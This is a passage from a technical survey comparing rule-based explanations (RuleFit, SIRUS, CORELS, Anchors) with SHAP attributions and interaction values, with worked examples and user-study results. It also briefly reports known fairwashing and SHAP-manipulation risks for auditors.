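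In a test on 100 simulated regression problems, each with 10,000 cases and 40 features, RuleFit was on average slightly more accurate than a standard boosted-tree method. Friedman and Popescu report that about 10 per cent of the candidate rules typically keep a nonzero weight, which would leave about 500 of 5,000. That is too many to read, so in practice a reader looks only at the top-ranked rules. But the accuracy figures describe the whole ensemble, and the top ten rules alone may reproduce its predictions poorly.

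### Different rules for the same model

We can also write the running model's single rule, "10 if A and B", as "10 if A, minus 10 if A and not B". Both versions give the same output for every input, but the first suggests that A and B play the same role, while the second suggests that A produces the output and the absence of B cancels it.

RuleFit's importance scores depend on which version the algorithm finds. With the single rule, A and B each score about 2.17, half of the rule's importance of 4.33. In the pair, the rule "A" has a support of 0.5 and an importance of 5, and "A and not B" has an importance of 4.33, which A and B share. A therefore scores 7.17, while B still scores 2.17. Aggregate SHAP is 2.5 for each feature in both versions, because SHAP depends only on the model's outputs and the distribution of the inputs. Spadaccini and colleagues consider RuleFit's scores inaccurate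 when rules have compensating effects, as they do in this pair.

LASSO would select the single rule here, since its penalty is 10λ and the pair's is 20λ. However, the penalty does not always distinguish between equivalent rule sets. "Add 10 if A" is equivalent to "start from 10 and subtract 10 if not A", and both have the same penalty because LASSO does not penalise the constant. The importance formula gives these two rules equal scores, because s_k(1 − s_k) is the same for a rule and its opposite. Friedman and Popescu give this symmetry as a reason for the formula.

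Rules can also appear to show an interaction that the model lacks. For example, "5 if A and B, plus 5 if A and not B" is equivalent to "5 if A", so A and B do not interact even though both rules contain them. Friedman and Popescu therefore warn that rules with several features do not prove an interaction, and they test for interactions on the whole ensemble instead of its individual rules.

### Fidelity, coverage, sufficiency and stability

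Fidelity describes a whole surrogate, while coverage and precision describe a single rule. Coverage is the share of inputs that meet the rule's conditions, and precision is the share of those inputs for which the model's output matches the rule's conclusion. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) calls precision "sufficiency". In the strict sense, a rule is sufficient if its conditions guarantee the output for every possible input that meets them, including inputs that never occur in the data. The features in such a rule form a sufficient set, and a minimal sufficient set is an abductive explanation.

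In the running model, four simple explanations have the following coverage and precision:

| Explanation | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| If A and B, then 10 | 25% | 100% |
| If A, then 10 | 50% | 50% |
| If not A, then 0 | 50% | 100% |
| Always 0 | 100% | 75% |

The surrogate "always 0" has a fidelity of 75 per cent and covers every input, but it is wrong in the only case where the model's output is not 0. The surrogate "if A, then 10; otherwise 0" also has a fidelity of 75 per cent, but it is wrong where A is true and B is false. A fidelity figure therefore needs an explanation of where the errors occur.

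Precision is also an average. Suppose a lender's model approves everyone with an income from 20,000 to 38,000 and rejects everyone from 38,000 to 40,000, and incomes are spread evenly over the range. The rule "if income is between 20,000 and 40,000, then approve" has a precision of 90 per cent, but it is wrong for every applicant above 38,000. *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2021) proposes the stricter condition that the prediction must hold with the stated probability at each combination of values the rule allows. To meet this condition, the lender's rule would have to stop at 38,000.

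A fully guaranteed rule tends to be long because it has to exclude every exception, however rare. For this reason, Amoukou and Brunel prefer rules that hold with a stated probability rather than with certainty. They also note that an input can have several sufficient explanations that differ greatly. When A and B are both false in the running model, "not A" and "not B" are each sufficient for an output of 0.

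Stability is a property of the method that produces the rules. In *SIRUS*, Bénard, Biau and colleagues (2019) call a rule method stable if two independent samples from the same population lead to similar lists of rules. They measure similarity with the Dice–Sorensen index, twice the number of shared rules divided by the total length of the two lists. Two lists of ten rules with six in common score 12/20, or 0.6. The index compares the rules as written, so the single rule and the pair of rules for the running model score 0 against each other, although they describe the same function.

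RuleFit scores badly on stability. Bénard and colleagues found that even repeated runs on the same data give quite different lists of rules, because of the randomness in its trees. LASSO makes this worse because rules from overlapping trees are strongly correlated, and a small change in the data can make it switch between two nearly interchangeable rules.

This also affects any margin of error given for a rule's weight. Spadaccini and colleagues point out that the usual calculation treats the rules as fixed in advance, although the algorithm built them to fit the same data. In a random forest, another common source of rules, each tree is trained on around 63 per cent of the cases. The regression then evaluates the rules on a dataset that includes those cases, so the margins come out too narrow.

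### A guarantee of stability

SIRUS, the method of Bénard and colleagues, obtains stable rules by keeping those that recur across many trees in a random forest. It grows the trees independently and allows splits only at fixed points, usually each feature's deciles. Without fixed split points, two trees would almost never share a rule, since one might split at 0.701 and the other at 0.702. SIRUS keeps the rules whose frequency in the forest exceeds a threshold, removes redundant ones, and combines the rest, using a simple average for classification.

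For numerical outcomes, *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction* (Bénard, Biau and colleagues, 2020) uses ridge regression with non-negative weights in place of LASSO. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the weights, so it spreads weight over similar rules instead of picking one of them.

They prove that the Dice–Sorensen index between the lists from two independent samples tends to 1 as the samples grow. In other words, with enough data SIRUS returns the same list every time. The theorem has several conditions:

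- The number of trees grows without limit, and so does the number of cases that each tree uses, although the latter becomes a vanishing share of the sample.
- The features are continuous, with a positive density everywhere, and the outcome is bounded.
- The threshold does not exactly equal the limiting frequency of any rule.

The theorem does not cover the running model, because the model's features are true or false. The theorem also gives no sample size at which the lists become stable, so evidence of stability on any actual dataset has to come from experiments.

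Bénard and colleagues compared RuleFit and SIRUS on eight public datasets. They fitted each method ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the data each time, and compared the resulting lists of rules. RuleFit's average stability ranged from 0.18 to 0.59, and SIRUS's from 0.58 to 0.96. Any two of these fits share most of their data, so two independent samples would probably give lower figures for both methods. RuleFit did poorly despite this overlap, and even after the researchers had rounded its data to the same ten intervals per feature.

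SIRUS also produced shorter lists than RuleFit (1 to 12 rules, compared with 5 to 58), but it was usually less accurate. On a dataset of house prices, SIRUS left 30 per cent of the variance unexplained, while RuleFit left 16 per cent. With about 50 rules, SIRUS left 20 per cent unexplained. On the diabetes data, however, SIRUS with 12 rules was almost as accurate as a full random forest.

Stability has little value on its own. As Bénard and colleagues point out, a model that always outputs the average is perfectly stable but uninformative. How much stability is desirable also depends on what the rules are meant to describe. Bénard and colleagues want rules about industrial processes, and an engineer has little use for rules that change with every new batch of data. In *CFIRE*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025) want rules that explain a particular trained model. Two equally accurate models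 can make the same prediction for different reasons, and a faithful method should then return different rules for each.

Most earlier evaluations of rule extraction used a single trained model per task, which cannot show whether a method works only on models that happen to be easy to explain. Müller and colleagues tested their method on 50 equally accurate models for each of 14 datasets, 700 models in all. They looked for consistently high agreement between the rules and the models, and took variation in the size of the rule sets as a sign that the method adapts to each model. The method found suitable rules for nearly all the models. Their test for completeness is lenient, since it requires only a rule for every class and precision above chance, but they also report high precision.

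### A guarantee of optimality

Most rule methods add conditions one at a time and never find out whether a better rule set exists. CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), which Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, introduced, settles this question for rule lists. A rule list is a sequence of the form "if …, else if …, else …", and each case gets the prediction of the first rule whose conditions it meets. CORELS minimises

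share of training cases misclassified + λ · number of rules

There are far too many possible lists to check one by one. CORELS builds lists from the top and calculates, for each unfinished list, a lower bound on the value that any completion could reach. Cases that the existing rules have already classified keep their predictions whatever rules follow, so if an unfinished list already misclassifies 20 per cent of the cases, no completion can have a lower error rate. If the best list found so far has a value below the bound, CORELS discards the unfinished list and all its extensions. When no unfinished lists remain, the best list found is provably optimal. Angelino and colleagues report that, on problems with hundreds of candidate rules and thousands of cases, CORELS usually found the optimal list within seconds and proved it optimal within about ten minutes.

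On ProPublica's data about re-arrest within two years, the result was a three-rule list like the one Rudin describes as being as accurate as COMPAS. It predicts re-arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. Angelino and colleagues caution that such lists should not guide policy because they are predictive models, not causal ones.

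The certificate covers the chosen objective on the training data, for yes/no features and a set of candidate rules prepared in advance. An analyst has to divide a continuous feature such as age into ranges before running CORELS, which does not test whether other ranges would work better. The certificate also does not guarantee any level of accuracy on new cases. If the analyst trains CORELS on another model's predictions instead of real outcomes, the error rate becomes the share of cases where the rule list's prediction differs from that model's. The certificate then guarantees that no list built from the same candidates has a better balance of fidelity and length.

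More than one list can be optimal. Suppose the candidates for the running model are single conditions and λ is 0.01. The list "If not A, then 0; else if not B, then 0; else 10" makes no errors and has a value of 0.02. The list that tests B first has the same value. Both are optimal, and a reader who sees only one might wrongly conclude that the feature in its first line matters more.

### A guarantee of precision

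Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, explain one prediction at a time with a rule under which the prediction is very likely to stay the same. The user sets a required precision τ and a permitted risk δ of falling short of it. *MAnchors* (2025), a paper on speeding up the method, formally states the goal as finding a rule that applies to the input, has a precision of at least τ with probability at least 1 − δ, and has the largest coverage among such rules.

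The method starts with a rule that has no conditions and adds them step by step. To test a candidate rule, it generates random inputs that meet the rule's conditions, runs the model on them and counts how often the output stays the same. For the input where A and B are both true, the precision is 25 per cent with no conditions, 50 per cent with A alone and 100 per cent with both, so at τ = 0.95 the anchor is "A and B". When both are false, the rule with no conditions has a precision of 75 per cent, so at τ = 0.7 it would count as an anchor even though it doesn't explain the output.

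The guarantee is probabilistic because the method works from samples. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an earlier paper on the same idea, explains that nobody can calculate the precision exactly for an arbitrary model. Sampling can still give a guarantee. For example, if a rule's true precision is below 95 per cent, the chance that 59 random inputs in a row all give the same output is below 5 per cent. After 59 successes, a user can therefore accept the rule at τ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05. Anchors uses more conservative bounds because its search tests many candidates, and one of them may succeed by luck.

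The guarantee for coverage is weaker. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), which analyses Anchors for text, notes that coverage can take a lot of computation, so the standard software looks for the shortest rule instead. Shorter rules tend to cover more inputs, but they don't always.

The precision of an Anchors rule is also measured on artificial inputs that the method generates. Amoukou and Brunel object that these inputs follow a different distribution from the real data. A rule with 95 per cent precision on artificial loan applicants may do better or worse on real ones, much as a SHAP value changes with the choice of game. Amoukou and Brunel also find that Anchors is unstable and tends to include more features than necessary, and its guarantee covers neither fault.

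### Faithful explanations that mislead

A surrogate can have high fidelity and still fail to show a large gap in a model's approval rates between groups. Suppose a lender decides on 100 applicants from each of two groups, and its model approves 60 from the first and 40 from the second. A surrogate rejects ten of the 60, approves ten applicants from the second group whom the model rejected, and otherwise agrees with the model. Its fidelity is 90 per cent, but it approves 50 from each group, so it doesn't show the model's gap of 20 percentage points. Reporting fidelity separately for each group would not reveal the gap, because fidelity is 90 per cent in both. An auditor would have to compare the model's own approval rates.

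*Fairwashing* (2019) shows that a company could produce such a surrogate deliberately. The method uses a version of CORELS that generates rule lists in order, starting with the best. Having many good rule lists is harmless when an analyst only wants to predict, but it lets a dishonest company choose one that closely imitates its unfair model while appearing fair. The rules are readable and their fidelity is real, so checking readability or fidelity would not reveal the deception.

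SHAP can also be manipulated. Amoukou and Brunel cite a 2020 attack by Slack and co-authors on SHAP and on LIME, another local attribution method. Both methods run the model on artificial inputs, which often look different from real ones. The attacker adds a detector for these inputs to a biased model, so that real people get the biased decision and artificial inputs get a harmless one. The attributions then mostly describe the harmless behaviour, and may give the feature behind the bias little or no credit when an auditor checks them.

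The attack breaks none of the Shapley axioms, because the game includes the model's outputs on artificial inputs and SHAP divides those outputs correctly. Anchors also generates artificial inputs, so a similar detector could probably mislead it. If an independent auditor fits a rule surrogate to the model's decisions on real people, the surrogate avoids both tricks, because real inputs never trigger the detector and the company does not choose the rules.

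## Whether people understand rules better than attributions

Whether people understand rules better than attributions is an empirical question, and the answer so far depends on the model, the task and what researchers measure. Yet researchers often take the readability of rules for granted. For example, *A Neuro-Symbolic Explainer for Rare Events* (Gama, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) uses rules to explain why a neural network predicts failures in Porto's metro trains. It calls rules one of the most interpretable kinds of model, citing earlier literature.

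### Measures of understanding

The most direct test is forward simulation, in which participants see an input and say what the model will output. In counterfactual simulation, they must change the input so that the output changes. In the running model, a participant given an input where A is true and B is false should answer 0 in forward simulation and make B true in counterfactual simulation.

Other researchers test whether an explanation helps people do a task. *The grammar of interactive explanatory model analysis* describes studies in which participants chose the better of several models or tried to identify models with bugs. Researchers also measure how accurate people's decisions are with the model's help, how quickly they answer, and their self-reported satisfaction or trust. These measures can give different results, since a person can be satisfied with a chart they have misread.

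Even two ways of asking for an opinion can give different results. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, turned SHAP values into short texts. Some texts used the most informative features, and others used features that people had also rated as easy to understand. When participants rated each text separately, the difference in ratings was not statistically significant. Other participants, asked to choose between the two kinds, chose the texts with understandable features significantly more often than chance. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey of user studies that found such inconsistencies common across trust, usability, understanding and task performance.

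### Speed, satisfaction and trust

*Explainable AI for Text Classification* (Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues, 2024) compared attributions with rules, and local with global explanations, using automatic metrics and a user study. The model classified film reviews as positive or negative. Attributions were more faithful than rules on the automatic metrics. A logistic regression surrogate, which gives each word a weight, matched the model's classification on at least 99 per cent of reviews, while a decision tree matched it on 76 to 88 per cent. However, the model was linear, which favours a linear surrogate, and the result might be different for a model with strong interactions.

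For the user study, they recruited 42 people online and asked them to classify reviews with and without an explanation. Rules shortened response times more than attributions did, and Anchors rules helped most. The participants' opinions were different:

| Explanation | Form | Scope | Mean satisfaction (1 to 5) | Chosen as most trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Weights | Global | 3.04 | 27 of 39 |
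| Decision tree | Rules | Global | 2.96 | 9 of 39 |
| Anchors | Rules | One prediction and similar cases | 2.62 | 1 of 39 |
| LIME | Weights | Local | 2.55 | 2 of 39 |

Participants' satisfaction depended on whether an explanation was global or local, and hardly at all on whether it used rules or attributions. Both global explanations scored higher than both local ones, but the two rule explanations averaged about 2.8, as did the two attribution explanations. Participants' comments suggest that they trusted explanations whose words seemed relevant to a film review. They were judging plausibility, so a surrogate could do well by listing sensible words that the model does not use.

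None of these results shows that participants understood the classifier. Cesarini and colleagues deliberately left out measures of people's mental models, which they considered too dependent on context to compare across methods. People can tell whether a review is positive without help, so a faster answer may only mean that they followed the hint. The user study also did not include SHAP.

### Predicting a model from rules or weights

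In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tested understanding more directly. They trained neural networks to classify wines by quality and mushrooms by edibility, using six attributes for each. Their 340 participants did 40 forward and 40 counterfactual trials. One group saw a small decision tree, another saw a weight for each attribute, and a third saw one or the other at random on each trial. In some trials, participants had to recall the explanation from memory. The weights came from a global linear surrogate and were not SHAP values, so participants had to multiply each weight by the attribute's value to get that attribute's contribution.

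Both explanations agreed with the network on 90 per cent of the cases shown. Someone who read either one perfectly would therefore score about 90 per cent in forward simulation, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

On the mushroom dataset, participants who could see the rules predicted 78.7 per cent of outputs correctly, compared with 65.6 per cent for those who could see the weights. When the rules were hidden, accuracy fell to 63.9 per cent on both datasets. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. On the wine dataset, participants who had learned the weights predicted 72.3 per cent of outputs correctly from memory, compared with 63.9 per cent for those who had learned the rules.

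Changing the output was harder. On the wines, participants succeeded in 43.6 per cent of trials with weights and 26.8 per cent with rules, while on the mushrooms there was no significant difference. Participants who used rules changed the attributes by smaller amounts, probably because they aimed just past a threshold they remembered from the tree. But the tree is a surrogate, and the network's threshold may be different. An exact number in a surrogate rule can therefore give a reader false confidence about how large a change is needed.

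Rawshan and colleagues suggest that rules worked better on the mushroom dataset because it has more nonlinear relationships and its tree was slightly smaller. If they are right, the better form of explanation depends partly on the shape of the model. It also depends on how people will use the explanation, such as whether a nurse can look at the tree during each decision or has to remember it.

These figures cover only people who could already read the displays. Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 participants who failed a simple comprehension test, almost half of everyone who took it. Accuracy among the general public would probably be lower for both forms of explanation.

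Earlier comparisons also had conflicting results. Rawshan and colleagues cite one study in which Anchors improved people's predictions and reduced their effort, and a broader one in which LIME helped more than rules did. In a third, with many participants, people found decision trees easier to interpret than logistic regression. Rawshan and colleagues conclude that the literature does not show any one method to be best in all cases.

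### Making decisions with SHAP charts and rules

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, compared a SHAP bar chart directly with an Anchors rule. They asked 288 people to approve or reject eight loan applications, with a bonus for each correct decision. The participants were divided among six conditions, or about 48 in each:

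- no AI
- the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy
- the same information with a SHAP chart
- the same information with an Anchors rule, including its precision and coverage
- the same information with three similar applications
- the same information with three counterfactual examples, which are altered applications that show what would change the prediction.

Cau and Spano expected the SHAP chart to lead to the most accurate decisions, but it produced no significant improvement. The p-value was 0.035, above the threshold of 0.01 they had set because they were testing several hypotheses. Counterfactual examples were the only other explanations to show any sign of a benefit in this test, and the Anchors rules showed none. The study was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could easily have missed a small one.

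The SHAP chart and the rule also did not differ significantly in how easy participants found them to understand. In written comments, 12 participants called the rules useful and easy to understand, while 12 said they were hard to understand or lacked reasoning. Eight found the SHAP charts helpful, and 10 wanted to know where the weights came from.

Accuracy in this study measured how often participants reached the correct loan decision, not how well they understood the model. The AI was right about only five of the eight applications, although participants were told that it was 83 per cent accurate. Someone who understood the AI perfectly and always followed it would have scored 62.5 per cent, and participants could do better only by noticing when it was wrong.

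Studies differ on which form of explanation helps people notice errors. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* reports that rules and examples often made people rely more on an AI's predictions, even incorrect ones. However, Cau and Spano cite an earlier stock-trading experiment in which, when the AI was confident but wrong, people overrelied on it more often with examples than with either rules or attributions.

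### Misreading attribution charts

Data scientists can also misread attributions. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) describes an observational study of 11 data scientists and a survey of 197. They used the SHAP software and a tool for generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. The study did not include rules, so it does not show whether data scientists would read them better. Kaur (2024) cites several studies in which practitioners and members of the public misused such tools or could not use them to judge a model accurately.

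*The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked experts about explanations under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Some called SHAP charts "uninformative" or "too difficult for me", and two thought they could mislead. One expert, however, said the charts allow people to understand the model. Another comment was that customers could use a chart to contest a decision even without understanding it, because they would know where to inquire further. An attribution might therefore be useful to someone like the Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract, even if it explains very little.

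Adding text to the charts makes people feel that they understand more. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) reports an earlier survey in which users strongly preferred SHAP or LIME charts with a ChatGPT summary to the charts alone. The survey asked people how well they thought they understood the explanation, but did not test their understanding.

A correct attribution also does not guarantee understanding. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), 200 people predicted the decisions of a simulated AI that classified artificial time series. The researchers constructed explanations that looked like attributions and made them 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent correct. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants predicted well above chance. Fewer people succeeded when the explanations were less correct, but accuracy did not fall evenly across participants. An average score can therefore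 hide the difference between people who can use an explanation and those who cannot.

None of these studies directly tested whether people can recover a conjunction, such as "A and B", from an attribution chart. Rawshan and colleagues' interviews with 24 students before their main study give some indirect evidence. Students who had weights either roughly multiplied and added them or looked at which influential attributes were high or low. Both strategies treat each attribute's contribution separately, so neither seems likely to reveal that two attributes work only together.

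Forward simulation might not reveal the problem. The best linear approximation of the running model starts at −2.5 and adds 5 for each condition that holds, so it gives 7.5 when both conditions hold, 2.5 when one does and −2.5 when neither does. A person who answers "10" when this total is above 5, and "0" otherwise, gets all four cases right, just like a person who knows the rule. To tell them apart, a researcher could ask how much the output changes when A becomes true while B is false. The output does not change, but someone using the weights would expect it to increase by 5.

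### The number and length of rules

Rules are probably easiest to read when they are few and short, but researchers have not established how many rules or conditions make them hard to read. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites psychological research showing that people quickly understand rule lists, at least when they have relatively few conditions. Rawshan and colleagues compared trees two and three questions deep, and lists of three and six weights, and found no significant effect of complexity. But they tested a narrow range, since a tree two questions deep has at most four paths and one three questions deep has at most eight.

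Their interviews suggest why longer rules might be harder to use. To follow a tree from memory, a person has to recall each attribute, its threshold and the branch that comes next. One student compared a value with 0.56 when the correct threshold was 0.72, and another could not remember which attributes the tree used. A mistake at any step can lead to the wrong prediction. With weights, a person who forgets a minor attribute may still get the sign of the total right.

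In Cesarini and colleagues' metric tests, the global decision tree had 20 rules, with about eight conditions each in most settings, while an Anchors rule usually had one or two conditions. Anchors may have saved more time because its rules were local, because they were short, or for both reasons, and the results cannot separate these effects.

The evidence from small trees may also not apply to rule ensembles. Each input follows one path through a tree, but a reader of an ensemble may have to add up several weights as well as check thresholds. RuleFit's lists of up to 58 rules are also much longer than anything Rawshan and colleagues tested.

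Even a short list can be hard to understand fully. *No silver bullet* gives an example with five yes/no features and five rules, followed by a default. When all five features are true, the rule that applies lists all five as conditions and predicts 1. The first two are enough for that prediction, because if any of the other three is false, another rule also predicts 1. A reader might still conclude that all five are needed, because seeing otherwise requires combining several rules, which may be difficult for most people. A participant could predict every output of this list correctly without noticing that the first two features are enough.

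### Explanations that combine the two forms

There is very little evidence about explanations that combine rules and attributions. In the mixed group in Rawshan and colleagues' study, participants saw either rules or weights on each trial. Seeing an explanation did not significantly change their accuracy in forward simulation. A computer model fitted to the participants' answers suggests that this group mostly relied on the tree, because following it takes less time than estimating contributions. The mixed condition tests whether people can switch between two explanations, so it provides little evidence about how they would read a single explanation that contains both.

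*Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models* describes a closer comparison, for a model that predicts the risks of radiotherapy for breast cancer. Participants evaluated the same model's output as a set of rules, as a radar chart of contributing factors, and as a list of factors with percentages. The factors' scores come from the rules. However, the charts and lists also group related factors and present them differently, so a preference for one of them would not show that the scores themselves helped. The study asks about perceived usefulness and ease of interpretation, and the surveys above show that such ratings are weak evidence of actual understanding.

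Neither study used Sovrano's RuleSHAP or Bayesian RuleSHAP. To test a combined explanation directly, researchers would give one group the rules, another the SHAP values and a third both, all for the same model. They would have to ask participants about interactions as well as predictions, since people can often predict a model's output without knowing which features interact.

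## What a list of importances cannot say about logical form

In the running model, aggregate SHAP gives A and B a score of 2.5 each. Three models with quite different rules give the two features the same scores, so the scores don't show which rule a model follows. Interaction values can distinguish these models. In one of the games described earlier, the running model has a single interaction value, which is the model's rule.

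### Four models with the same importances

A and B have the same probabilities as before. Of the other three models, one outputs 10 if at least one condition holds, one outputs 10 if exactly one holds, and one adds 5 for A and 5 for B. The table gives A's SHAP value on each input. B's values are the same with the "only A" and "only B" columns swapped.

| Model | Average output | Both true | Only A true | Only B true | Neither true | Aggregate SHAP, A and B |
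|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 if A and B | 2.5 | +3.75 | +1.25 | −3.75 | −1.25 | 2.5 and 2.5 |
| 10 if A or B | 7.5 | +1.25 | +3.75 | −1.25 | −3.75 | 2.5 and 2.5 |
| 10 if exactly one | 5 | −2.5 | +2.5 | +2.5 | −2.5 | 2.5 and 2.5 |
| 5 for A plus 5 for B | 5 | +2.5 | +2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 | 2.5 and 2.5 |

Any ranking or weighting based on the two aggregate scores is therefore the same for all four models. A and B correctly tie in each model, since they play identical roles. But the scores do not show whether A and B have an effect only together, substitute for each other, cancel each other or act separately.

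Averaging removes much of this information. An analyst who plots A's SHAP values for many inputs can see that, when A is true, the value is always +2.5 in the additive model but either +3.75 or +1.25 in the running model. This variation shows that something else affects A's value in the running model. The SHAP values for a single prediction are not enough to show this. For example, a model that starts at −5 and adds 7.5 for each condition that holds has an average output of 2.5 and outputs 10 when both conditions hold, so SHAP gives each condition 3.75. On that input, its SHAP explanation is identical to that of "10 if A and B".

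Shapley effects, which divide the output's variance among the features, do only slightly better. They give each feature 9.375 in the "and" and "or" models, 12.5 in the "exactly one" model and 6.25 in the additive one. But each feature would also get 9.375 in an additive model with weights of about 6.12 instead of 5.

### Interaction values

The interaction value of A and B is

v({A, B}) − v({A}) − v({B}) + v(∅)

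This is A's marginal contribution when B is already known, minus its contribution when nothing is known. If A and B contribute separately, the two are equal and the interaction value is 0. When both conditions are true, the interaction value is different in each of the four models:

| Model | v(∅) | v({A}) | v({B}) | v({A, B}) | Interaction value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 if A and B | 2.5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | +2.5 |
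| 10 if A or B | 7.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | −2.5 |
| 10 if exactly one | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| 5 for A plus 5 for B | 5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 0 |

In the "and" model, the conditions contribute more together than separately. In the "or" model, B adds nothing once A is known, so the interaction value is negative.

These signs hold for one input. When A is true and B is false, the interaction value is −2.5 in the "and" model and +2.5 in the "or" model. If an analyst averages absolute interaction values over all inputs, as aggregate SHAP does with attributions, both models again look the same, with a score of 2.5. The signed average is 0 in all four models. So a global list of interaction strengths can show that A and B interact without showing how.

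Functional decomposition avoids this problem by recording each effect as a function of the features instead of a single number. The model becomes a sum of a constant, a function of each feature, a function of each pair, and so on. For the running model, the constant is 2.5, and each condition adds 2.5 when true and subtracts 2.5 when false. The joint term adds 2.5 if A and B are both true or both false, and subtracts 2.5 if they differ. In the "or" model, the constant is 7.5 and the joint term has the opposite sign. The same terms give the output on every input, so the decomposition is a global explanation.

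When the features are independent, SHAP values can be computed from the decomposition by dividing each joint term equally among its features. When only A is true, A gets its own 2.5 and half of the joint −2.5, which makes +1.25. A model with no joint terms is a generalised additive model, and each feature's SHAP value then depends only on that feature. Conversely, if every feature's SHAP value depends only on that feature, the model is additive, because the base value and the SHAP values sum to the model's output (the efficiency property). *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and Back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2023) concerns this link, and *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the works that extend Shapley values to interactions.

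### Harsanyi dividends

The proof that the Shapley value is unique used an amount c_T for each set T of features. Game theorists call it the Harsanyi dividend of T, after the economist John Harsanyi. Its formula is

c_T = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |L|) · v(L)

where the sum runs over every subset L of T, including T itself and the empty set. For one feature, the dividend is v({A}) − v(∅). For two, it is the interaction value above. In larger sets, it is whatever the whole set adds beyond the dividends of its smaller subsets.

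The equal shares from that proof give the formula for the Shapley value in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023):

φᵢ = Σ c_T / |T|, summed over every set T that contains i

In the "or" model, with both conditions true, the dividends are 2.5 for A, 2.5 for B and −2.5 for the pair. A's SHAP value is its own dividend plus half the pair's, or 2.5 − 1.25 = 1.25. The dividends can't be recovered from the Shapley values, because a game with n features has 2ⁿ − 1 dividends but only n Shapley values, and many different sets of dividends give the same Shapley values.

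So far, v has been the expected output used by SHAP. Suppose we use the baseline game instead and set every absent feature to "false". For the input where both conditions are true, the dividends are now:

| Model | A | B | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 if A and B | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 if A or B | 10 | 10 | −10 |
| 10 if exactly one | 10 | 10 | −20 |
| 5 for A plus 5 for B | 5 | 5 | 0 |

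When absent features are always set to false, A has no effect without B, so the conjunction has a single dividend of 10, which is the rule "if A and B, then 10" with its weight. SHAP's own game gives three dividends of 2.5 because learning that A is true already makes an output of 10 more likely.

The same holds for any model whose features are all yes/no conditions. For the input where every condition is true, the model's dividends in this game are the weights of a rule ensemble that reproduces the model on every input. We can read each dividend as the weight of a rule, or split it equally among the rule's conditions and add up each condition's shares to get its Shapley value. For example, the conjunction's weight of 10 becomes 5 for A and 5 for B.

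This correspondence depends on the baseline and the input. If absent features are true instead of false, and we explain the input where both conditions are false, the same conjunction has dividends of −10 for A, −10 for B and +10 for the pair. This is the pattern of an "or", because the output falls by 10 if A or B is false. If absent features are false and only A is true, the output is 0 whichever features are present, so every dividend is 0 and an analyst who explained only that input would find no rule.

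### Limits on the size of interactions

Twenty features have 1,048,575 dividends, too many to read, but only 190 pairs, so many methods keep only interactions up to a chosen size. One such method is Faith-Shap, which Tsai and co-authors introduced in 2023. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the closest approximation to the game that uses interactions up to that size. "Closest" means the best weighted fit, with weights like those of Kernel SHAP, which count sets with very few or very many features most heavily. With a limit of one feature, Faith-Shap gives the ordinary Shapley values.

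If the model has no interactions above the size limit, Faith-Shap's values equal the dividends. Otherwise, Faith-Shap spreads the larger interactions over the smaller sets. For example, suppose the rule is "if A, B and C, then 10", absent features are set to false, and the limit is two. The rule's only dividend belongs to all three conditions together, but Faith-Shap gives each pair +5 and each single condition −1.67. These values add up to 10 when all three conditions hold, but to 1.67 when only two hold, where the true output is 0. A reader who sees three separate pairs might conclude that any two conditions are enough to raise the output substantially.

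She proposes transforming the worths of the sets instead of adding interaction terms. The method learns an increasing transformation after which the features' contributions add up as nearly as possible. For example, in a winner-takes-all game, a set is worth as much as its best member. "10 if A or B" is such a game when absent features are false. If we raise the worths to the tenth power, add them, and take the tenth root, two features worth 10 each combine to 10.7, close to the correct 10. The approach cannot handle "10 if A and B". Each condition alone is worth 0, and the transformation must keep 0 at 0, so the contributions add up to 0 under any such transformation.

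### Neural networks as AND and OR interactions

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University uses interactions to argue that the reasoning of neural networks has a simple logical form. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) explain one input at a time. They choose nine or ten parts of the input, such as phrases in a prompt or patches of an image, and run the network with every combination of these parts masked. They then fit a sum of two kinds of term to the network's outputs. An AND interaction adds its weight when every part in a set is visible, and an OR interaction adds its weight when at least one is.

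The OR terms shorten the account. "At least one of these ten words" takes 1,023 dividends to express, or a single OR term. "10 if exactly one of A and B" becomes "10 if A or B, minus 10 if A and B".

There are many ways to divide a network's output between the two kinds of term. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) describes a LASSO-like procedure that looks for the division with the sparsest interactions. Zhang and colleagues do this by minimising the total absolute weight, but more than one division can have the same total. For example, "5 for A plus 5 for B" gives the same outputs as "5 if A and B, plus 5 if A or B", and both have a total weight of 10. The procedure could therefore report two interactions for a model that has none.

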